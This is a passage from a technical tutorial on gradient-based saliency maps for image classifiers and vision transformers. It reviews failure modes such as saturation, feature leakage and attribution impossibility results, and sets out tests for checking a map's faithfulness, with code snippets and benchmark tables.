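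With more noise, the map averages gradients over a wider neighbourhood of the image. In the capped sum at (1, 1), the averaged gradient equals the probability that noise pushes the sum below 1. That probability is about one in a million for $\sigma = 0.15$, 0.08 for $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.24 for $\sigma = 1$. Moderate noise therefore does not solve the saturation problem, and stronger noise gives a value that depends on $\sigma$.

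On real images, the noise level may matter less within the usual range. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares noise of 10% and 15% of the input range, using 50 noisy copies at each level. The two settings scored 0.77 and 0.79 on a test of whether the map's peak falls on the object, against 0.56 for the plain gradient. Better localisation is only indirect evidence that the model uses the pixels the map highlights.

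### A term shared by all class scores

Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between class scores, so adding the same vector to every row of the classifier's weight matrix can change a class-score map without changing any prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret point out more generally that adding the same function $g(x)$ of the image to every score leaves all probabilities unchanged but adds the gradient of $g$ to each score's gradient. Since $g$ can be any function, the map of a single class score can take any form.

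Suppose an image has two patches with values $a$ and $b$, and a model's score is $2a$ for "cat" and $b$ for "dog". At $a = b = 1$, the probability of "cat" is 73%. Adding $10b$ to both scores leaves that probability unchanged, but the gradient of the cat score changes from (2, 0) to (2, 10). In the saliency map, patch $b$ therefore goes from black to five times as bright as patch $a$.

This change does not affect quantities computed from the probabilities, including the probability itself, its logarithm and the cross-entropy loss. It also does not affect the difference between two class scores. In the example, the gradient of "cat minus dog" is (2, −1) before and after the change. Unlike the gradients of the loss and the probability, this gradient doesn't shrink toward zero when the network is confident.

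The norm of the output token can also be sensitive to image patches that don't affect the prediction, because the token may contain a part that raises all class scores equally or that the classifier ignores.

Training with cross-entropy does not directly constrain $g$, because the loss does not depend on it. In practice, score gradients often resemble the object, even though the loss would allow them to be shapeless. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a class score partly acts as a measure of how typical an image is of its class, so its gradient reflects the structure of the data. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one version with an extra term that strengthened this behaviour, another with a term that weakened it, and a third with a penalty on large gradients.

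They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured how much accuracy the standard network kept. Gradients from the strengthened version and from the version with the penalty identified dispensable pixels better than the standard network's own gradients did. A map can thus pass such a test without being computed from the network under test. The result fits their hypothesis, but smoother networks also have less noisy gradients, which alone could explain the improvement. They advise practitioners against using gradients of single class scores at all.

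People who control a model can also deliberately change its explanations without changing its predictions, so a map from the model's owner is weak evidence in a dispute over what the model uses.

### Do the brightest pixels contain the most information?

These functions show what can go wrong, but trained networks might avoid such cases. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more for the prediction. They trained a network and ranked each image's pixels by the gradient of the predicted class's score. They then made two datasets, one with only the top-ranked pixels and one with only the bottom-ranked pixels, setting all others to zero. They trained a new network on each dataset and subtracted the bottom-pixel accuracy from the top-pixel accuracy. A positive difference supports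 the assumption, and a random ranking gives zero on average.

They kept between 5% and 100% of the pixels and averaged over five runs:

| Data | Network | Result with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Multilayer perceptron | Positive at every level below 100% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Multilayer perceptron | No better than a random ranking at most levels |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet-50 | Negative when keeping less than 40% |
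| ImageNet-10 (photographs in 10 broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Negative when keeping less than 40% |

For the two convolutional networks, the dimmest pixels were thus more useful for training than the brightest. But after *adversarial training*, which trains a network to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its input, the difference was positive on all four datasets. On house numbers, with 10% of the pixels kept, it was roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than for the ordinary network.

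The test measures what a newly trained network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may not be what the original network used. The original network's gradients determined which pixels remained, so the pattern of those pixels could also reveal the class. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the new networks learn the same features as the old one, and that it is inconclusive when all features are equally informative. The test also ranks single pixels, so the result need not hold for sums over whole patches.

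Their second experiment avoids most of these problems because the relevant pixels are known in advance. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a meaningless square pattern. The networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking the meaningless block left almost every prediction unchanged, so they did not need it. Yet the gradients of the ordinary networks highlighted both blocks.

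When the digit was always on top, the gradients of newly trained networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues conclude that the gradients also mark places where the digit appears in *other* images, an effect they call *feature leakage*. The plain sum at (1, 0) has the same property. A network that has to respond to a digit in either position is sensitive to both, and the map correctly shows this. But a reader who takes the map as showing the evidence in this image will be wrong about the position without the digit.

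They also prove a version of this for a simplified dataset in which each example has $d$ blocks and one block from the first half contains the signal. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin between classes whose gradient has the same norm in every block of the first half and is zero in the second. Its gradient therefore shows which blocks can contain the signal, but not which one does in a given example. In experiments with ten blocks, trained networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way, while the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted the block with the signal.

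All these networks are multilayer perceptrons or convolutional networks. Nishankar and colleagues found that rankings of explanation methods on convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers, so Shah's numbers may not hold for a vision transformer either. There is some reason to expect leakage in a vision transformer, because it applies the same weights at every position and must recognise objects wherever they appear. The two-block experiment would be easy to repeat on one. With patches of 7 by 7 pixels, each block would have 16 image tokens, and one could compare the total gradient norm of the two blocks before and after fixing the digit's position.

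### An impossibility theorem for completeness

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that completeness can make Integrated Gradients less reliable than a plain gradient for questions about a network's behaviour near a given input. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and *linear*. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method that averages over sets of features, have both properties.

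Consider the question whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases slightly. Someone answers it from the feature's attribution score alone. Let $p$ be the probability of a correct answer for the least favourable rising model, and $q$ the same for the least favourable falling model. The theorem states that

$$p + q \le 1.$$

A coin toss already achieves this, with $p = q = 0.5$. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours near the input, such as "does not respond" and "responds strongly".

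A case with one input shows why. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, and compare

$$f_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = 2x - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1).$$

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. But at $x = 2$ the first has a slope of 1 and the second has a slope of −1, so the plain gradient distinguishes them. The general proof shows that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution score, some model has both.

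The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere.

ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption when the behaviour being studied is piecewise linear. ViT-Base uses smooth activation functions and can only approximate piecewise linear models, so the theorem gives strong reason for caution with vision transformers but does not strictly apply to them.

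Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that attribution methods fail outside the worst cases that $p$ and $q$ describe, which training may never produce. They prove that a complete and linear method gets the direction wrong more than a quarter of the time even in a very simple family of one-input functions with a random coefficient. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, so it cannot explain their failure on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the image networks are further from linear than the tabular ones.

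Several possibilities remain open. If the model is known to be linear, all these methods recover its behaviour. A user can also run the model repeatedly on changed inputs. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit change of a feature, and the question is whether it changes by at least $\epsilon$ when the feature rises by up to $\delta$. Testing $n$ random values never raises a false alarm and finds a real effect with a probability of at least

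$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

For $L = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs give a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten pixels, such as those of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a probability above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. Replacing whole patches takes far fewer runs, but it tests only the effect of those particular replacements.

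### The first-order response

A gradient gives the *first-order response* of the output quantity at one input, meaning its rate of change for small enough steps. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient separates features with a negligible effect from those with a clear one. Complete and linear attribution methods cannot guarantee this.

The gradient at one point predicts the effect of small enough changes, but it does not show how small they must be, which depends on the function. For the oscillating function, raising both inputs from zero by 0.00001 changes the output by 0.00011, as the gradient predicts. Raising both by 0.1 changes it by about 0.1, whereas the gradient predicts 1.1. Setting an image token vector of length 30 to zero is a step 3,000 times as long as a change of 0.01. For the capped sum at (1, 1), the zero gradient is exactly right for every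 change that keeps $a + b$ above 1, but it contains no information about the output when the sum falls below 1.

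## Testing a map before relying on it

A wrong heatmap can look as convincing as a right one, so a map needs tests that don't depend on its appearance. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least compute, since two forward passes can expose a coding error, while finding out what the network uses may take hundreds.

### Comparing the gradient with a finite difference

The first thing to test is the code. Moving an image token a short distance $h$ along its gradient, and then the same distance the other way from its original position, gives two outputs. Their difference divided by $2h$, called a *finite difference*, should equal the token's gradient norm.

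```
f = lambda t: block(t)[0].norm()       # the output quantity
i = 1 + r.argmax()                     # brightest patch; row 0 is CLS
d = zeros_like(x)
d[i] = g[i] / g[i].norm()
print((f(x + h*d) - f(x - h*d)) / (2*h), g[i].norm())
```

The finite-difference step must be neither too long nor too short. In the earlier example with three tokens, token C has a gradient of 0.0840. A step of 0.1 gives an estimate of 0.0845, but a step of 1 gives 0.128 because the function curves. Short steps amplify rounding errors. If the output is about 50, single precision can be off by about 0.000003. This causes an error of at most 0.0003 in the finite difference with a step of $h = 0.01$, but the error can reach 0.3 with $h = 0.00001$. Double precision removes this problem for any sensible step.

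A further check is to repeat the comparison for a few dark patches and in random directions, where the finite difference should equal the dot product of the gradient and the direction. Recomputing the unscaled norms of the whole map in double precision can then rule out rounding error.

A finite difference cannot show that the code draws patches in the wrong place, because both numbers come from the same row of the array. You can check the placement by changing the pixels of the top-left patch and seeing which token entering the first block changes, since only one should.

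Methods that alter the backward pass fail this comparison by design because they no longer compute the derivative. Nishankar and colleagues instead test HiLRP, a relevance-propagation method, by checking that the modified network gives the same class scores as the original. The largest difference on one model was below $10^{-6}$.

### Adding faint noise to the image

Next, add noise too faint to see and compute the map again. *Max-Sensitivity* records the largest change over several noisy copies. In a common form, with $M(x)$ for the map of image $x$ and $\delta_j$ for the noise,

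$$\mathrm{MS}(x) = \max_j \frac{\|M(x + \delta_j) - M(x)\|}{\|M(x)\|}.$$

The benchmark that Nishankar and colleagues published in August 2026 includes this test. It covers 13 explanation methods on eight networks, using one random seed and 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a dataset that supplies object outlines. The plain gradient of the class score had a Max-Sensitivity of 2.69 on ViT-B/16 and 0.77 on ResNet-50. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, reduced these to 0.70 and 0.24.

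Scores from different studies are not comparable. The benchmark uses three noisy copies per image, while *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, by Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, uses ten and a different software library, and reports a score of 0.41 for SmoothGrad on a ViT-Base model. Averages can also be far from the typical score. Nishankar and colleagues tested Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that uses higher derivatives, on 100 images. The median score was 2.0, but the mean was 18.1 because a few images had extreme scores, the worst of them 523.

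A stable map can still be useless. Attention rollout had the best score on ViT-B/16, 0.09, but its maps were nearly flat, and a map that did not depend on the image at all would score a perfect 0. An unstable map may be correct if the network itself reacts strongly to the noise, so it helps to record how much the output changes too. If the output token barely changes while the bright patches move, the map holds only for that exact input, and it would be unwise to interpret individual patches.

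Another version of this test is to shift the image slightly. Nishankar and colleagues shifted images by whole attention windows on Swin-T, a small windowed transformer. With the shift accounted for, the gradient maps had a rank correlation of only 0.41 to 0.61 with the maps of the unshifted images, compared with about 0.90 for HiLRP. The network's response also changed slightly, so some of the change in the maps may be genuine.

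### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

A map that explains what a network has learned should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on convolutional networks and multilayer perceptrons in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomized the layers cumulatively, from output to input, and compared the map with the original after each step. In a second version, they randomized only one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in the others.

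Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, gave almost the same map even when the whole network was random. Its maps resembled those of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks had random weights, and the rank correlation of the absolute values also showed this similarity. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Gradient norms have no sign, so token maps can only be compared by absolute value, which tends to make maps look more alike.

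Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set. Gradient maps from these networks differed substantially from those of normally trained ones. This test is rarely practical for a large vision transformer because it needs a full training run.

Resetting weights to random values tests a receptive-field map only if the map depends on those weights. The CLS token leaving block 11 does not depend on block 12 or the classifier, so resetting them leaves its map unchanged. Resetting block 11 changes the map, but the tokens entering the block stay the same, and each token's gradient still contains the factor $1/\sigma$ from LayerNorm, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that token's features. With small random weights, attention is nearly uniform, so the new map should mostly show $1/\sigma$. A strong correlation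 between the new map and the trained one would suggest that $\sigma$ affects which patches are bright more than learned attention does.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder and colleagues similarly object that resetting weights from the top down preserves the activations in the layers below. Channels with large activations tend to dominate the output regardless of the weights above them, so even a faithful method may give similar maps before and after the reset. They also show that uninformative noise passes the test easily, because one noise map does not resemble another.

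Gradient maps can also pass this test because of noise. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a low correlation after the reset may come from that noise. The previous test gives a reference point. If adding faint noise to the image already lowers the map's correlation with the original to 0.3, a correlation of 0.1 after the reset is weak evidence that the map depends on what the network learned.

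Hedström and colleagues proposed two revised tests in 2024. One averages each map over noisy copies of the image before comparing maps. The other measures how much more complex the map becomes when all weights are random, which avoids comparing two maps patch by patch. This second test assumes that a trained network's map should be simpler, but a network that used the whole image evenly would rightly have a complex map.

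Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in the test. A photograph of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network may respond to it just as a trained one does, and similar maps from the two networks can both be correct. On tasks where the trained network has to ignore part of the image, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed the test. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to rank methods.

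People can claim too much when a map passes a randomization test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) resets the layers of a vision transformer variant one by one, finds low similarity between the maps before and after, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The low similarity shows that the map depends on the weights, but not that the network needs the bright patches. Testing that requires changing the image or the tokens.

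### Removing patches

A *deletion* test removes image patches one step at a time, starting with the brightest on the map, and records the class score after each step. A faster fall in the score indicates a better map. An *insertion* test starts with an empty image and restores the brightest patches first, so a faster rise is better. Removing patches in random order gives the baseline.

In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) delete image patches in both orders. On ImageNet, their own method averaged 0.548 when they removed the map's dimmest patches first and 0.165 when they removed the brightest first. The gap of 0.382 is harder to explain by general damage to the image than either score alone, since both tests remove the same number of patches.

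The trouble is that a photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, and the network may react to the holes. Englebert and colleagues repeated the insertion test with four fills on 5,000 images and eleven methods. Three of the methods on ViT-Base show how much the fill matters (RISE averages random masks, weighted by the class score they produce):

| Method | Blurred image | Mean colour | Black | Random |
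|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| RISE | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Integrated Gradients ranked first of eleven methods with a blurred fill and last with every other fill. It also had the best deletion scores with every fill. In one example, though, the score fell because the test removed pixels scattered all over the image, and the bird was still easy to recognise. A falling score therefore doesn't guarantee that the test removed the object. Removing whole patches makes it less likely that the score will fall while the object is still recognisable.

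Transformers offer a way to avoid fills. They accept any number of tokens, so one can delete a patch's token after adding the position embedding and before the first block:

```
keep = [0] + [j for j in range(1, 197) if j not in removed]
y = blocks(tokens[keep])[0]
```

When tokens are removed, the remaining ones keep their original positions, and nothing replaces the missing ones. Englebert and colleagues build their own maps this way, keeping 98 of the 196 image tokens in each run. Blocking attention to a token in every layer has the same effect on the CLS token as removing it, but blocking it in only one deep layer does not, because other tokens already contain some of its content.

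Dropping tokens still produces an unnatural input for a network trained only on full grids. It also requires an architecture that can work without a regular grid, which excludes standard Swin. Dropping a patch measures the effect of its absence. Testing whether its particular content matters requires replacing it with the patch at the same position in another photograph.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) shows how much the method of removal affects the result of a deletion test. It evaluates explanations of a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. HiResCAM multiplies activations by gradients position by position, and gradient attention rollout adds class gradients to attention rollout.

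| Method | Black fill | Darkest value in the scan | White fill | Blocked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With a black fill, every method looks about as good as a random order, probably because the fill is far outside the range of real scans and damages the prediction wherever it is placed. Blocking attention separates the methods clearly. Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the top-ranked method changes with the fill, but this is weaker evidence because the confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap throughout. The study covers 116 test scans and a classifier with 57% accuracy.

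They also found that maps made for one class have an advantage when the test tracks that class's score. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes worsened its deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. A receptive-field map is not specific to any class, so its deletion test should measure how far the output token moves rather than a change in a class score.

### A faithfulness score that measured mostly noise

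*Faithfulness Correlation* alters random sets of pixels instead of deleting pixels in order. For each set, one adds up the map's values, alters the pixels and records the drop in the class score. The result is the correlation between the sums and the drops. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, the averages for all methods and networks lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a rank test showed no consistent difference between the methods ($p = 0.57$).

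In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the networks being so robust to masking that removing an important region hardly changes their output score. The benchmark's settings may matter as much. Each set contained 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, and each image had only 20 sets. Correlations computed from 20 unrelated pairs of numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the benchmark reports standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.25 across images. The correlation for any single image was therefore close to pure chance. The result is a reason to distrust this configuration, but it does not show that the methods are equally faithful.

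The HiLRP paper instead compares maps with sampled *Shapley values*, which are computed by adding segments of the image in many random orders and averaging the change that each segment causes. On Swin-T, using 50 images, the rank correlation with these values was 0.21 for the plain gradient, 0.31 for SmoothGrad, 0.52 for Grad-CAM and 0.53 for HiLRP. This comparison accounts for combinations of segments, but it still requires some way to represent a missing segment.

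### Planting a feature with a known answer

Nobody knows what the correct map looks like for an ordinary photograph, so one way to test a map is to build a task that the network can solve only by using a known part of the image. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, and both reached 99% accuracy. In the examples they show, each network's gradient map highlighted the object that determined its answer.

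They also paired small photographs from two groups of classes, for instance an espresso and a baboon, in random positions, with only one group determining the label. After fine-tuning, an 18-layer convolutional network reached about 77% accuracy, and its maps for the correct label highlighted the relevant photograph, while an untrained network's maps covered both. The evidence is limited to example maps, with no score for the whole dataset. The result also differs from that of the two-block experiment by Shah and colleagues, where gradients highlighted the meaningless block as well. A test with a planted feature should therefore cover many images and vary the feature's position.

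To confirm that the network uses the planted feature, one has to move or remove the feature and check that the prediction changes as expected, because high accuracy alone does not prove it. The result then applies only to the retrained network and to a conspicuous feature. For example, a method that finds a red square may miss a dependence on texture spread over half the image.

A map of a single block can be tested against a known connection pattern without any training. One way is to mask the CLS token's attention to a chosen group of image tokens and recompute the map. The masked tokens have no other route to the CLS token within that block, so their gradients must be exactly zero, and any nonzero value points to a bug.

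### Matching the object

Localisation tests compare the map with the position of the labelled object. The *Pointing Game* counts how often the brightest pixel falls inside the object's bounding box. The *energy score* is the share of total brightness that falls inside the exact outline. These are the results in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues:

| Method | Pointing, ViT-B/16 | Pointing, ResNet-50 | Energy, ViT-B/16 | Energy, ResNet-50 |
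|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random point or uniform map | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

On ViT-B/16, the brightest pixel of a plain gradient map was hardly more likely to fall inside the object's box than a random point. But the energy score was clearly above its baseline, so the map as a whole favours the object. Rankings of methods were also only weakly correlated between networks, with an average rank correlation of 0.35 between pairs.

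Whether the pointing score of 0.65 is clearly better than random depends on how many images were tested. The benchmark reports using 1,000 images, which would put the score about 2.6 standard errors above random. The HiLRP paper reports nearly all the same pointing scores but says they came from 100 images, which would put the score less than one standard error above random. It also warns that preparing images with the wrong colour statistics invalidates the maps. The benchmark applies the same ImageNet statistics to all eight networks, which may not suit all of them.

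These are all gradients of class scores with respect to pixels. The benchmark did not test gradient norms of tokens, so its results are a reason for caution about token maps but don't show how accurate those maps are.

The Pointing Game is also too easy. The objects in ImageNet-S are large and central, and Nishankar and colleagues found that a fixed bright spot in the middle, which ignores the image, saturates the test. The same spot beat every saliency method on two other common localisation scores. When Englebert and colleagues left out images whose box covered more than half the area, SmoothGrad scored 0.50 on ViT-Base, below Integrated Gradients at 0.63. In the benchmark, SmoothGrad scored 0.85 and Integrated Gradients 0.64.

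Even with better data, localisation would not test whether the network uses the regions a map highlights. If a network recognises ships by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and scores badly, while a map that always outlines the ship scores well. In the breast MRI study, most class-specific maps of a malignant scan highlighted the lesion, yet their deletion scores over the test set differed widely. Localisation can still show that a map is not random, and an unexpected bright area, such as a watermark, can suggest what to remove next.

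### Auditing one claim

Suppose a researcher computes the gradient of the CLS token's norm as it leaves block 11 of ViT-B/16, with respect to the tokens entering that block, for 200 random photographs. On average, 60% of the total gradient norm falls on the top-left 7 by 7 patches, which make up a quarter of the grid. The researcher concludes that "the CLS token at layer 11 reads mainly from one corner".

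Testing the claim requires deciding what result would make it false. "Reads mainly" can mean that the CLS token changes more when it loses access to the 49 corner tokens than when it loses access to the other 147. "Corner" refers to positions in block 11, which may hold information from elsewhere in the photograph.

| Test | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|
| Finite difference in double precision | The numbers disagree, so the map is invalid and the claim has no support |
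| Faint noise | The corner's share swings between 20% and 70% while the CLS token barely moves |
| Mirror every photograph | The bright corner moves to the top right, so it follows the content of the images |
| Random weights in block 11 | The corner still has about 60%, so the spread of its tokens may explain the brightness |
| Block attention to the corner, then to the rest | Blocking the rest moves the CLS token further |
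| Swap in corner tokens from other photographs | The CLS token barely moves, so it takes little from the corner that is specific to the image |

Blocking attention is the decisive test, because it measures what the claim asserts:

```
corner = [1 + 14*row + col for row in range(7) for col in range(7)]
rest = [j for j in range(1, 197) if j not in corner]
base = next_norm(block(x)[0])                # what block 12 receives
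for group in (corner, rest):
    y = next_norm(block(x, cls_ignores=group)[0])
    print((y - base).norm())
```

The option `cls_ignores` blocks the CLS token from attending to the group by setting its attention scores for those tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. If blocking the corner moves the CLS token by 1.2 on average and blocking the rest moves it by 3.0, the claim is false, even though the map passed the numerical check. That could happen if the corner tokens had unusually small norms, since LayerNorm would then enlarge their gradients.

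If both numbers are small, a further run with all 196 image tokens blocked is needed. If the CLS token then changes a lot, the corner and the rest can substitute for each other, and neither is the main source. If it still barely changes, block 11 adds little from any image token, and the CLS token mostly keeps what it gathered in earlier blocks.

Planted features and object outlines do not help much in testing this claim. It is about an existing network on ordinary photographs, and whether an object lies in the corner does not show where the CLS token gets its information.

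If the claim passes this test, it applies only to positions in block 11. Extending it to the photograph requires dropping the corner patches before the first block and comparing the result with dropping the other 147. If dropping the corner patches has little effect but blocking the corner tokens in block 11 has a large one, those tokens probably store information from the rest of the image.
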